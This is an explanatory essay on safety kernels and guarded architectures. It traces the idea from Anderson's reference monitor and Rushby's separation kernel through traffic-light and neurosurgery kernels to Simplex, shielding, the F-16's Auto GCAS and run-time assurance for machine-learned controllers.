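# Rushby's safety kernel and guarded architectures for AI systems

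## What is a safety kernel, and where did the idea come from?

A safety kernel is a small, verified piece of software that enforces stated safety properties in a computer system, whatever the rest of the software does. The computer scientist John Rushby examined the idea in a 1986 talk. He took it from computer security, where engineers had spent more than a decade trying to make the secrecy of everything on a machine depend on one small program.

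Safety kernels are needed because much of the software that controls aircraft, power stations and medical devices is too large to verify, that is, to show by proof or by exhaustive analysis and testing that it does what its specification requires. Wika writes in *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies* that even great effort gives no assurance that such software will run as dependably as it must. Verifying a small program is far more realistic. Designers therefore try to make the system's safety depend only on a small part, and verify that part, so that they don't have to worry about bugs in the rest as far as safety is concerned.

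A hazard is a state of the controlled system that can lead to an accident. Engineers distinguish hazards from accidents because a hazard often turns into an accident only through events they can't control. Rushby (1994), in *Critical System Properties*, gives the example of air traffic control. The accident is a mid-air collision, and the hazard is planes getting closer than, say, two miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The control system can try to prevent the hazard, but a collision also requires pilots to fail to notice or avoid each other, and the system can't control how alert they are.

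A safety policy is a precise rule that the software must never break, such as an upper limit on a current or a required delay between two actions. Engineers derive policies by working backwards from hazards to the software actions that could cause them. In ordinary computing, a kernel is the innermost part of an operating system. It controls the hardware directly, and other programs have to go through it to reach a disk, a screen or a motor. This makes it a good place to enforce rules, because a bug in another program can't send the motor a forbidden command unless the kernel lets it through.

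### The reference monitor and the security kernel

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but no commercial system could reliably keep them out of each other's files. The Air Force assigned a panel to the problem, and Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported its conclusions. The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes programs to take over the operating system from inside. Testing couldn't show that a system was safe from such a user, because a team that failed to break in would have shown only that it hadn't found a way. Every known team that had tried to break into a system had succeeded.

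The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the user behind it may do. The list works like a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism, which Rushby later labelled as follows:

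- Tamper-proof: no other program can alter it.
- Complete: every access goes through it, with no way round.
- Correct: it enforces the policy properly, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test it in full. Without that, Anderson argued, nobody has any basis for certifying the system.

Anderson wrote that if designers exempt some programs from the checks, those programs become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. These exemptions turned out to be the main problem with the approach.

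Anderson used GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer, as an example of failure. The hardware contained a sort of reference monitor, a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, a program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. Even if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse in full, and people had already broken into it several times.

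Most hardware at the time offered only two settings, checked and unchecked, and an operating system needed wide access to memory to do its work. As Anderson explained in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), the whole operating system therefore ran with full privileges, and all of it had to be correct. The remedy was to move the few functions that affected security into a security kernel, the small part of an operating system that implements the reference monitor. The rest of the operating system could then contain bugs or even hostile code without giving away secrets.

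### Trusted processes

In practice, real systems kept needing programs that broke the kernel's rules. The usual military policy let a program read only data at or below its own classification, and write only at or above it, so that secret data could not flow to a lower level. In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) showed how quickly this policy caused problems, using the example of a print spooler, the program that queues documents for a shared printer.

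If the spooler and its queue are both at the highest level, ordinary users can't look at their own print jobs, even to check their progress. So designers leave each queued file at its owner's level and run only the spooler at the highest level, where it can read everything. But the spooler then can't delete a file after printing it, because deleting counts as writing and the file is at a lower level. The practical solution is to exempt the spooler from the rule against writing to lower levels. Engineers called a program with such an exemption a trusted process. KSOS, a secure operating system of the time, had trusted processes for printing, backups and parts of its network connection.

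Security then depended on the kernel and all the trusted processes together, as Anderson's completeness requirement had already implied. This larger collection came to be known as the trusted computing base. Rushby saw a worse problem: the formal models of the time covered the kernel but did not specify what an exempt program must do to deserve its exemption. He wrote of the kernel and trusted processes together that "we do not know what it is that we have to prove".

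Rushby's strongest example was the ACCAT Guard, a device that passed messages between a highly classified computer system and a less classified one. Messages going up passed automatically, while a human officer had to approve each message coming down. Its builders put it on the KSOS kernel, which allowed information to flow only upwards. Half of the device's job therefore fell to trusted processes built solely to bypass the kernel, so the kernel seems to have contributed little. Verifying those processes also took far more effort than planned.

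### The separation kernel

Rushby argued that the problem was that designers had used the kernel to impose one policy on every part of the system, when different parts need different rules. For example, a secure printer service must put the right classification on each cover page and must not mix two people's jobs. These duties are specific to a printer service, and no general rule about reading and writing covers them. His alternative begins with a thought experiment.

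The design starts as if every component ran on its own computer, connected only by a few wires that the designer has chosen. Much of the security comes from this layout, since a component can't leak anything to a computer it has no wire to. The designer then identifies the few components that make security decisions, specifies what each must do, and verifies only those.

Rushby's worked example is an encryption device that sits between a computer and a public network. It has a "red" component, which handles readable data on the computer's side, and a "black" component, which handles traffic on the network's side. Between them is the encryption unit. Red and black also have to exchange some routing information in readable form, so a second wire, the bypass, runs around the encryption unit. The danger is obvious: red could send the user's data down the bypass unencrypted. The red software is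 too large to verify, so the designer puts a small component called a censor on the bypass, which checks that whatever passes has the rigid form of routing information. The encryption unit is trusted hardware, which leaves the censor as the only security-critical software in the design. (The censor isn't perfect. Red could still hide a little data in legitimate-looking messages, and Rushby claimed only that a fairly simple censor can cut this leakage to an acceptable level.)

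Separate boxes are expensive, though, so the last step is to put all the components back on one processor. A separation kernel then isolates the components and limits how they communicate, and does nothing else. It must give each component an environment that, from inside the component, is indistinguishable from a private machine with the chosen wires attached. Because the kernel contains no security policy, there is no system-wide rule from which the censor would need an exemption.

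Such a kernel can be very small. The Secure User Environment, which was running at Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, took up about 5,000 words of memory, including data. Its designers kept it small by giving each component a fixed area of memory and exclusive use of its own devices, and by leaving out scheduling. Each component ran until it released the processor, so one could stall all the others. Rushby set that problem aside as a matter of reliability, which is reasonable when the aim is to keep secrets but would be hard to justify in a machine that has to apply the brakes.

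Proving directly that components have no hidden channels besides the permitted ones is awkward, so Rushby proposed cutting the permitted ones first. In software, a channel between components A and B is a piece of memory, X, that A writes and B reads. To cut it, one replaces X with X1 wherever A uses it and with X2 wherever B uses it. If A and B are then completely isolated from each other, X was the only channel between them.

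Isolation itself then needs a definition. Let RED(s) stand for the state of red's imaginary private machine when the real, shared machine is in state s, and BLACK(s) for the same on black's side. Suppose the real machine performs an operation on red's behalf and moves from state X to state Y. Rushby required that

RED(Y) = op(RED(X)) and BLACK(Y) = BLACK(X),

where op is the operation as it would have run on red's private machine. In words, red gets exactly the result that it would have got alone, and black's side doesn't change at all. Four more conditions deal with input and output devices and the order of events. Red's devices may affect red only in ways that depend on red's own state and the device's activity, other devices may not affect red at all, and both red's outputs and red's next operation must depend on red's state alone. Rushby called the method proof of separability. Its advantage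 over the standard technique of the time was that it covered interrupts, the signals by which devices break into a running program, and handling interrupts was a large part of what this kernel did.

In *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, Rushby (1984) later connected these ideas to the reference monitor. He describes an office where untrusted clerks fetch folders from vaults, and a guard in the hallway checks which vault each clerk may enter. However good the guard is, he is useless if the offices have connecting doors. Of Anderson's three requirements, only correctness is a property of the guard himself, while being tamper-proof and complete depends on the building. On this view, a trusted computing base consists of a mechanism that keeps components apart, plus a few small trusted components that each make one kind of decision.

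### Interlocks and Leveson's design techniques

Safety engineers had arrived at similar devices separately, mostly through work on machinery. Rushby lists three. A lockin keeps a system inside its safe states, and a lockout keeps it out of hazardous ones. An interlock controls the order of events, so that event A can't happen before event B, or while C is going on. A familiar example is the door switch on a high-voltage cabinet, which breaks the circuit when someone opens the door.

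Software can also be designed to fail safely. Rushby borrows an example from Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who was adapting the methods of safety engineering to programs. A nuclear reactor's protection program compares a set of measurements with their limits, marks any that are out of bounds as "tripped", and shuts the reactor down if certain combinations have tripped. The program is safer if it starts with every measurement marked as tripped and clears each one only after finding it within its limit. If it stalls halfway, it causes a needless shutdown, which costs money but hurts nobody. If it started with everything untripped, a stalled program might never reach the reading that mattered. The safer design works because a reactor has a safe state to fall back on. Rushby names flight control as the standard case where there is no safe alternative to normal service.

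Leveson started from the consequence to avoid rather than the software's specification, since the specification might itself be the source of the danger. In 1983 she and a colleague, Harvey, published a method called software fault tree analysis, in which the analyst supposes that the program has already caused a hazard and reasons backwards to find out how it could have. They tried it on a spacecraft's flight and telemetry control program, about 1,250 lines of assembly code. Rushby reports that in two days they found a failure that could have destroyed the spacecraft and that an independent test team had missed. Because this was a single small program, the result is little evidence of how well the method works on large ones.

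By 1986 this work had grown into a project called Murphy, which Leveson (1986), in *Building Safe Software*, described as a set of techniques and tools under investigation for making software safer. Her design proposals from these years come close to a safety kernel. She proposed that designers separate the functions that can cause a hazard from those that can't, so that the critical part stays small enough to examine closely. They would also limit the authority of the remaining software, so that an error in display code, for example, can't start a motor. Finally, they would add independent monitors that track the system's condition without relying on the software they check.

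Much of this resembles the security work. Separating critical functions is like Anderson's extraction of a kernel from an operating system, and limiting authority is like Rushby's chosen wires. Rushby himself remarked that a security kernel is essentially a lockin for secure states. The security engineers also demanded that the mechanism be impossible to bypass, and they had a way of proving that it was. *Safety kernel* was already a loose term for several designs, and *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies* distinguishes Rushby's version on this point, because it enforces its policies whatever the application software does, while the others protect a system only if the application uses them properly.

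Rushby brought the two traditions together in a talk in October 1986, at a Glasgow symposium on what safety and security engineers could learn from each other. In the published version, *Kernels for Safety?* (Rushby, 1989), he asked whether a kernel could guarantee properties other than security, particularly safety. He concluded that it could for certain faults of commission, in which software does something it should not.

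## What can a safety kernel guarantee, and how did it fare when tried?

Rushby limited his claim to faults of commission because a kernel doesn't direct the programs above it. As he later explained, it influences them only through the facilities it does not provide. If the kernel offers no way to pass data between two programs, and no other way exists, the data can't pass, however faulty or malicious the programs are.

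Rushby thought this gives control mainly over communication. A kernel can isolate programs from each other, restrict them to certain channels, or make them run in a fixed order. His example of a fixed order is "ready, aim, fire". The kernel can block the firing program until the aiming program has run, but can't ensure that the aiming program pointed the weapon at the right target.

A kernel can't prevent faults of omission, for the same reason. It can stop a program from opening a valve by withholding the facilities to do so, but it can't make a program open one. An apparent exception arises when the only way to switch on an X-ray source is through a kernel routine that also records the patient's dose. Nobody can then take an X-ray without recording the dose, though the kernel still can't make anyone take an X-ray that the patient needs. Rushby regarded such cases as a second-order effect,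 because the kernel enforces the recording only by denying programs every other way to switch on the source.

### The formal statement

In "Kernels for Safety?" Rushby also characterised the guarantee formally. Paul Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, restated the result. To show that a kernel maintains a safety property P, one generally has to prove that

∀α ∈ op*: P(α)

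Here op stands for any single operation the system can perform, inside or outside the kernel, and op* is the set of all sequences of such operations, of any length and in any order. α stands for one of these sequences, ∈ means "belongs to", ∀ means "for every", and P(α) means that the property holds for α. The whole line means that P holds whatever operations the system performs, in whatever order.

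The proof can be short even though there are infinitely many sequences of operations. It requires showing that P is true when the system starts, that each kernel operation keeps it true, and that operations outside the kernel can't change any of the variables in P. P then holds after any number of operations. The purpose of this approach is to avoid having to examine the software outside the kernel.

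The formula also shows why omissions are a problem. The possible sequences include those in which the program never performs some necessary operation, and the empty sequence, in which it does nothing. If P required the program to have closed a valve, these sequences would make P false. A designer can avoid this only by assuming that some operation is certain to occur, such as a timer waking the kernel every tenth of a second. That assumption needs its own justification, because withholding facilities doesn't ensure that the operation occurs.

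Ammann drew out two conditions for a kernel of Rushby's kind to enforce safety:

- The designer must be able to define the safety property at the level of the kernel, which means that the kernel controls every variable the property mentions.
- Nothing that happens outside the kernel can make the property false.

The first condition is harder to meet in safety than in security. The files that a security kernel protects are inside the computer, whereas a hazard is usually a physical state outside it. Ammann gives the example of a reactor that must shut down if it overheats. The corresponding rule for the software is that it always issues a shutdown command within a certain time after a sensor reading passes a threshold. A kernel might control the command but not the temperature, so someone else has to make sure that the sensor measures the temperature and that the command shuts the reactor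 down.

### A kernel for traffic lights

Ammann wanted to try Rushby's idea on something realistic and chose traffic-light control, which is harder than it looks. A controller's source code could exceed 10 megabytes, and the controller had to handle road sensors, network messages, front-panel commands, and emergency vehicles demanding right of way. Gowen and Collofello had built several versions of a traffic-light program to compare verification methods, and most contained hidden safety-critical faults.

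Ammann took his safety rules from an industry standard. Slightly simplified, they are:

- P1: of any two conflicting directions, at least one has a red light.
- P2: before a light leaves red, every conflicting light has been red for a set time, the red clearance, so that cars can leave the junction.
- P3: a light stays yellow for a set time before it changes.
- P4: after an error, the lights flash for a minimum time before normal operation resumes.

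The rest of the software can change a light only by calling the kernel, which checks the relevant conditions first. Before turning a direction green, for example, the kernel checks that the light is red, that all conflicting lights are red, and that each has been red for long enough.

The standard also sets a minimum time for green. Ammann's first draft enforced this rule, but he later left it out. Cutting a green short isn't dangerous, and the controller must be able to do so to let an ambulance through.

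Real traffic lights already had a hardware monitor outside the controller, which forced the lights into a safe flashing state if it detected a conflict or too short a delay. Ammann argued that a kernel would still add protection, because it could enforce the settings for the particular junction. Suppose a traffic engineer specifies four seconds of yellow and two seconds of red clearance for the east–west road, so that six seconds must pass between the end of the east–west green and the start of the north–south green. If a faulty program tries to start the north–south green after five seconds, the kernel blocks the change, but the monitor allows it because it applies the same minimum of 2.6 seconds to every direction at every junction. That minimum has to be low because drivers won't put up with long delays at junctions that don't need them.

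The kernel would also catch the error before anything reached the lights. The controller could then recover without drivers noticing, and a log would record that the software was at fault. But the kernel can't replace the monitor. A short circuit can light two conflicting greens after the controller has issued a safe sequence of commands, and only the monitor would detect it. Ammann's first condition applies here because the kernel controls the commands and not the lamps.

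Ammann also replayed a known bug. Leveson and two colleagues had used fault tree analysis on a small traffic-light program and found a sequence in which the north–south light went from green to red with no yellow. If that program had to change its lights through the kernel, the kernel would refuse the change. More generally, the kernel would catch every violation of the four rules as it was about to happen, while fault tree analysis comes with no guarantee of finding them all. (The kernel catches the bug only when the program runs, though, so Ammann recommended using both.)

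All of this existed only as a formal specification, informal proofs and a sketch in the programming language Ada. The sketch wouldn't compile as printed, because it swaps the definitions of two data types. The work shows that one can write down a kernel of Rushby's kind for a real application and argue convincingly that it meets the formal statement, but not how such a kernel performs at a junction.

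The example also illustrates the problem of omission. Suppose the main program crashes and leaves east–west green all night. No conflicting light is green and no light has changed too soon, so all four rules hold. Drivers on the other road eventually lose patience and cross on red. Ammann noted that interruption of service is a safety concern in traffic control, but his four rules don't require the lights to keep changing.

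### The neurosurgery device and the reactor

John Knight and Kevin Wika, computer scientists at the University of Virginia, worked with two larger systems. The first was the Magnetic Stereotaxis System, an experimental device for brain surgery. Six superconducting magnets around the patient's head move a small permanent magnet, the "seed", through the brain to a tumour or other treatment site, and two X-ray cameras track it. The second was the university's two-megawatt research reactor, which sits in a pool of water.

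They first worked out which safety policies each system needed, and *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies* reports 42 for the surgical device and 43 for the reactor. The samples below show how much these policies differ in what they would require of a kernel.

| Policy | System | Kernel's task | What the kernel relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current requested for a coil stays between −100 and +100 amps | Surgery | Refuse | The request itself |
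| An X-ray source is off for 0.2 seconds before it comes on | Surgery | Refuse | A clock |
| The total X-ray dose in an operation stays below 100 millirem | Surgery | Refuse | A running total of the dose |
| The coil currents go to zero if the seed moves faster than 2 mm per second | Surgery | Act | The seed's position, a clock and working power supplies |
| The reactor shuts down if coolant flow falls below 3,400 litres per minute | Reactor | Act | A flow measurement and working control rods |
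| The regulating rod moves at least once a second to suit the reactor's power | Reactor | Act continually | A power measurement, a clock and a correct calculation |

Knight and Wika hoped to build one kernel that engineers could reuse across applications. They drew a general fault tree, a diagram of how computer-controlled devices fail, and sorted the policies into 12 categories by the kind of failure each dealt with. Five categories concern operation and failure: system operation, device operation, device failure, the response to failure, and software error. Four concern inputs: commands from the software to devices, input to the software, sensor readings, and what the operator enters. The other three are operator error, the information shown to the operator, and configuration or application data.

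Once Knight and Wika removed the specific numbers, the two sets of policies looked very similar. A reusable kernel could therefore contain general checks, and engineers would fill in the limits for each machine. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because Knight and Wika confirmed the categories on the same two systems they had derived them from. A third system would have been a better test.

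They chose the six of the 12 categories most closely tied to the operation of devices for their prototype, reasoning that devices are what actually hurt people. Enforcing the other categories would have brought less benefit and made the kernel slower, more expensive and harder to check. So even as designed, the kernel would leave some safety policies to other software.

Knight and Wika's design also combined enforcement with safety services, which work only if the application uses them. A service might check whether a coil current is within limits, but a programmer can forget to call it, or a bug can skip the call. The formal statement therefore holds only for sequences in which the application behaves properly. The kernel would enforce certain important policies by itself and help the application enforce others. Only the policies it enforces by itself have the guarantee that Rushby described.

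Working with a real device, Wika and Knight also found that the kernel would have to coexist with large amounts of unreliable software, including operating and windowing systems that its designers hadn't written (*A Safety Kernel Architecture*, 1994). A kernel that runs on top of an ordinary operating system depends on that system to keep it running and to keep other programs from reaching the devices. Claims for the architecture were therefore careful. *Enforcing safety policies in advanced digital reactor control systems* (1994) promises compliance with safety policies whatever "the majority of the software" does, provided that the kernel itself operates correctly.

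The group built a kernel. According to Knight, in *Safety Analysis*, they wrote the policies in a formal language, generated the kernel's code from them automatically, and integrated it into the surgical device's software. Knight says that tests showed "excellent performance", but he gives no figures, and the phrase could refer to the kernel's speed or to how well it enforced the policies. Wika concluded that a kernel could feasibly enforce a significant set of policies directly related to devices, and do so reliably despite certain component failures. These results concern feasibility and don't show how many dangerous faults the kernel would have stopped in use.

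Testing the whole device was hard, partly because the X-ray and high-energy equipment wasn't available for routine tests. In *Testing a Safety-Critical Application*, Knight, Cass and colleagues describe simulated devices and a program that stood in for the surgeon. They accepted that no practical number of tests could show the software as a whole was dependable enough, so they aimed to test a few properties exhaustively. For example, they rounded the angles a surgeon could enter to a tenth of a degree, which left only 3,600 possible angles in a full circle, few enough for a computer to try them all.

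They also used "reversal checks". Calculating the coil currents needed to produce a desired force on the seed is very complicated, but calculating the force from the currents is simple. So once the software has calculated the currents, it can calculate the force they would produce and compare it with the force the surgeon requested. One of the 42 policies required this check before every movement, with the direction correct to within five degrees. This is a much stronger safeguard than the 100-amp limit, which would allow a current of 90 amps when the right value was 40. It also suggests how a small kernel might check a complicated program without repeating its work, at least where checking an answer is easier than finding it.

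### Rules that require action

The limit on the seed's speed is harder to enforce than the limit on the current. For the current limit, the kernel compares a number with 100 and rejects the command if the number is too large. For the speed limit, it has to locate the seed, measure how far it has moved, and set the currents to zero in time, because the seed keeps moving if the kernel does nothing.

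The seed's position comes from software that finds it in X-ray images, a computation that Knight and his colleagues describe as complex. Including this software would mean the kernel is no longer small, but leaving it out makes the safety rule depend on a program outside the kernel. Another policy sets the currents to zero when the vision system can't find the seed, but this doesn't help if the system reports the wrong position without signaling a failure. A second, independent measurement would help, but it would be outside the kernel.

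Timing is just as important. If a display program could hold on to the processor, as components could in the Secure User Environment, the kernel might not detect that the seed was moving too fast. The kernel needs a timer that other software can't switch off, or a processor of its own. Knight and Wika's scheme for detecting device failures also depends on timing. Two of its four signs of failure are a device's failure to respond to a command and the absence of a regular "heartbeat" signal, and the kernel can detect a missing signal only if it has a time limit for the signal's arrival.

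All of this is consistent with Rushby. A kernel can perform actions, and the Virginia policies rely on it to do so. But the guarantee then depends on the sensors, the clock, the power supplies and the kernel's own correct operation, as well as on its ability to refuse. The kernel also needs a safe action to take. Cutting the current is a safe action for the surgical device, but an aircraft would need a simple, trusted backup controller that can keep it flying.

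A kernel that acts also raises the question of what checks it. *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014), an article on embedded software, argues that the same task should not perform an action and monitor it for faults, because a task that gets the action wrong will probably get the monitoring wrong too. Verification reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since a proof about a program doesn't protect against failure of the processor running it. The traffic-light cabinet seems a better model than a kernel alone, because it has a kernel in the controller and a separate hardware monitor outside it.

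### Wrong requirements

A more basic objection follows from Leveson's work. Rushby reports that she and the sociologist Charles Perrow attribute most accidents to poor foresight in design and to faulty requirements, including wrong assumptions about how the controlled system behaves. A kernel doesn't solve these problems, because it enforces whatever rules it is given. If an engineer sets a yellow light to three seconds at a junction where lorries need five to stop, Ammann's kernel will enforce the three seconds. Ammann called deriving the right rules crucial but put it outside the scope of his paper.

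Leveson's textbook *Safeware* (1995), drawing on the safety engineer Willie Hammer, says that people used to blame accidents mainly on component failures, but more accidents now come from dangerous designs and interactions among components. A kernel copes badly with interactions that involve things it doesn't control. Each part of a system may stay within its own limits while the combination is dangerous, and no rule about a single device would catch that.

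Still, some terrible accidents happen when a simple rule that everybody understood is broken. Ammann mentions the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that injured patients because the intensity of its beam didn't match the position of a turntable in its path. A kernel that controlled the beam and had a reliable reading of the turntable's position could have kept the beam off when the two didn't match.

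The objection about requirements also has a partial answer. A list of 42 policies is short enough for a surgeon and a physicist to read together, and they can question a limit of two millimetres per second without knowing how to program. In an ordinary system, the same limits might be scattered through thousands of lines of code, where they wouldn't find them. Writing the rules formally also helps. While working through his proofs, Ammann found that he had forgotten to state that a direction of traffic can't conflict with itself. Without that condition, his rules would have allowed a light that could never turn green.

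But this kind of review is much better at finding a wrong rule, such as one with a number that is too high, than a missing one, because nothing on the page points to a hazard that nobody thought of. Knight and Wika expected their count of 43 policies for the reactor to rise as they analysed its requirements in more detail. A kernel built from their list would not have enforced the policies they had yet to find.

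## How can a simple guard keep a machine-learned controller safe?

A kernel that only refuses commands can't land an aircraft or stop a car. A guarded architecture for a machine that has to keep moving therefore adds a backup controller, a simple program that can take over and do something safe. Engineers first used this arrangement with conventional software that was too complex to verify, and it suits machine-learned controllers because they are also too complex to verify. A machine-learned controller gets its behaviour from training on examples, and is typically a neural network with millions or billions of numerical weights. Nobody can yet analyse those weights well enough to show that the controller will behave safely in every situation. A guard avoids this problem by checking only the situations that arise.

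### The Simplex design

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the best-known version, Simplex, in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. An untrusted controller normally runs the machine, a verified backup controller stands by, and a guard selects which one controls it. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

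Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle using the example of sorting a list. Bubble sort is slow but simple enough to verify. A second program is much faster, but nobody can verify it. The system runs the fast program first, but allows it only to rearrange the items, so that it can't add, change or lose any. A verified checker then goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the system uses bubble sort instead. The output is therefore always correct, however bad the fast program is. As with the reversal checks in the neurosurgery device, this works because checking the answer is easier than finding it.

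Controllers are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a particular command is the right one. Sha's guard instead checks whether the backup could still recover if the machine carried out the command. It rejects any command that might leave the backup unable to recover, and allows the rest. This check doesn't require any information about the controller's goal or how well it is performing.

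Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal one is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and the secondary one is based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle. Sha adds that the untrusted software must not be able to corrupt the backup or the switching mechanism, which is Anderson's tamper-proof requirement again. Sha also requires that the backup always run on time, which is the timing problem that the Virginia kernel had.

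### When the guard has to act

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The guard and the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, and the car then slows by 5 m/s every second. It covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres during the delay. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 400 ÷ 10 = 40 metres. The guard has to act when the obstacle is at least 50 metres away. At 49 metres the car may still seem to be driving normally, but the backup can no longer stop it in time.

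Suppose the car's perception system overstates the distance by 10 metres. The guard acts at a reading of 50 metres, when the true distance is 40. The car travels 10 metres during the delay, which leaves 30 for braking. The square of the speed at impact is 20² − 2 × 5 × 30 = 100, so the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. The brakes work as specified, and a proof that the guard always acts at a reading of 50 metres would still be valid.

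A designer who expects the distance reading to be wrong by up to 10 metres can make the guard brake at 60 metres instead of 50. The car then stops in time, but when the reading is accurate it brakes 10 metres earlier than necessary, even for obstacles that the main controller was about to avoid.

### Shielding

The point of no return is easy to work out for a car on a straight road, and a computer can work it out for more complicated systems. A shield is a guard that a program computes from a formal safety rule and a model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A shield is useful during training as well as afterwards, because the program will otherwise try dangerous actions as it learns.

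The algorithm works as follows:

1. State the safety rule, which divides states into permitted and forbidden ones.
2. Model the environment by listing, for each state and action, every state that could come next.
3. Start with all the permitted states. Remove any state in which every available action could lead outside the remaining set. Repeat until there is nothing more to remove.
4. While the system runs, allow an action only if every state it could lead to is in the final set.

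In symbols, let W₀ be the set of permitted states and Next(s, a) the set of states that could follow if the system takes action a in state s. Each round computes

Wₖ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wₖ : for some action a, Next(s, a) ⊆ Wₖ},

where ⊆ means "lies entirely within". With a finite number of states, the sets must eventually stop shrinking. The final set contains exactly the states from which the system can stay safe forever, if the model is right.

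Suppose a toy car moves along a row of squares and must not cross a line. At each step it can raise or lower its speed by one or keep it the same, and it then moves as many squares as its new speed. If it is two squares from the line at speed 3 and brakes, it moves two squares and reaches the line at speed 2. Even if it brakes again, it moves one more square and crosses. The algorithm removes the state "at the line, speed 2" in the first round and "two squares away, speed 3" in the second. So if the car is five squares away at speed 2, the shield blocks it from accelerating, because that would put it two squares away at speed 3. The car may keep its speed, because it could still stop before crossing the line.

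Alshiekh and colleagues described two ways to connect a shield to a learner. The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses, or it can check the chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe. Either way, the shield always has a safe action available as long as the system starts inside the final set, so it doesn't need a separate backup controller. It can also be more permissive than a Simplex guard, which has to intervene before one particular backup can no longer recover, even if another strategy would still work.

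How much the shield reduces performance depends heavily on the model. If the toy car's model allowed the brakes to fail at any step, the algorithm would remove every state in which the car is moving, and the shield would keep the car parked. If the model left out brake failure, the car could drive normally, but the guarantee wouldn't cover a real failure. Models can also grow too large. Ten variables with 100 possible values each give 10²⁰ states, too many to list one by one, so designers need simplified models or more efficient ways to represent the states.

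### A guard in service

The F-16 fighter has carried a guard of this general kind since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground, performs a recovery manoeuvre and hands control back. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed it with Lockheed Martin. The system uses GPS and a digital map of the terrain, and AFRL says it starts the recovery "at the last instant". An earlier intervention would get in the way of fighter pilots, who often fly low on purpose.

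AFRL's undated summary *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system, Auto GCAS, with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Fruits of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes one case in which a pilot lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and the system rolled the aircraft upright. AFRL also states that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these.

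The saves are good evidence that a guard can rescue a machine from a controller that has failed completely, but they don't show how often the system intervenes needlessly. The controller was also a human pilot, who rarely comes close to needing the guard. A machine-learned controller might need it far more often, which could lead to more accidents even if the guard worked equally well.

The standards organisation ASTM uses Auto GCAS as a worked example in F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the current edition of a standard first approved in 2017. The standard, written mainly for unmanned aircraft, covers run-time assurance, in which a system's safety depends on checks during operation as well as, or instead of, verification beforehand. The untrusted part, which ASTM calls the "complex function", can be a neural network, a commercial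 product with no available source code, or a pilot.

The ASTM standard distinguishes two limits, which correspond to the two distances in the braking example. The outer limit marks the edge of safe operation, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole guarded system. The guard switches to the backup at the inner limit. Designers have to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. They may use the system only where the guard can detect trouble and a backup can deal with it. The standard also recommends that they set an acceptable rate of false alarms and prevent rapid switching between the two controllers.

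Following the standard doesn't by itself get an aircraft certified. When ASTM wrote it, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such functions, and ASTM expected the standard to help fill that gap.

The guard and backup may use only data that the system has checked, which is especially hard to ensure with machine learning. A program can check that a compass heading is between 0 and 360 degrees and compare it with readings from other instruments. But if a camera system reports an empty road, no check of this kind will reveal that it has missed a pedestrian.

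### Guards that depend on learned perception

The perception problem is central to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), a report by Robin Bloomfield, a system safety specialist at City, University of London, and Rushby. They start from the observation that any system that acts effectively in the world needs a world model, a representation of its surroundings and of how they change. A guard needs one too, to predict what an action will do. Ordinary physics can supply the part about how things move, which leaves the question of where the guard gets its picture of what is around it.

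An assuredly guarded system has a guard that uses no machine learning, so engineers can verify the guard by conventional means. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a drone that must stay inside a geofence, a defined region of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the drone, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, whatever the AI controller does. Auto GCAS seems similar, since mountains don't move and engineers can map them in advance.

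In an unassuredly guarded system, the guard depends on machine learning. A self-driving car's guard may use sound physics to check whether a manoeuvre is safe, but it usually relies on a learned perception system to locate pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that safety checks against a faulty model do no good.

They illustrate the problem with the crash in Arizona on 18 March 2018, when an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Lidar classified her as "other" at 5.2 seconds and as a vehicle at 4.2, then switched between the two. It classified her as a bicycle at 2.6 seconds, as unknown at 1.5 and as a bicycle again at 1.2. Because the classification kept changing, the software never determined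 which way she was going.

At 20 m/s, the speed in the braking example, a car covers 112 metres in 5.6 seconds, more than twice its stopping distance. So the sensors had detected something early enough, but the world model lacked information the car needed. A guard that relied on the same model would have lacked it too. Bloomfield and Rushby note that this car combined its sensors particularly poorly and that better methods are now in use, though nobody knows how to provide assurance for those either.

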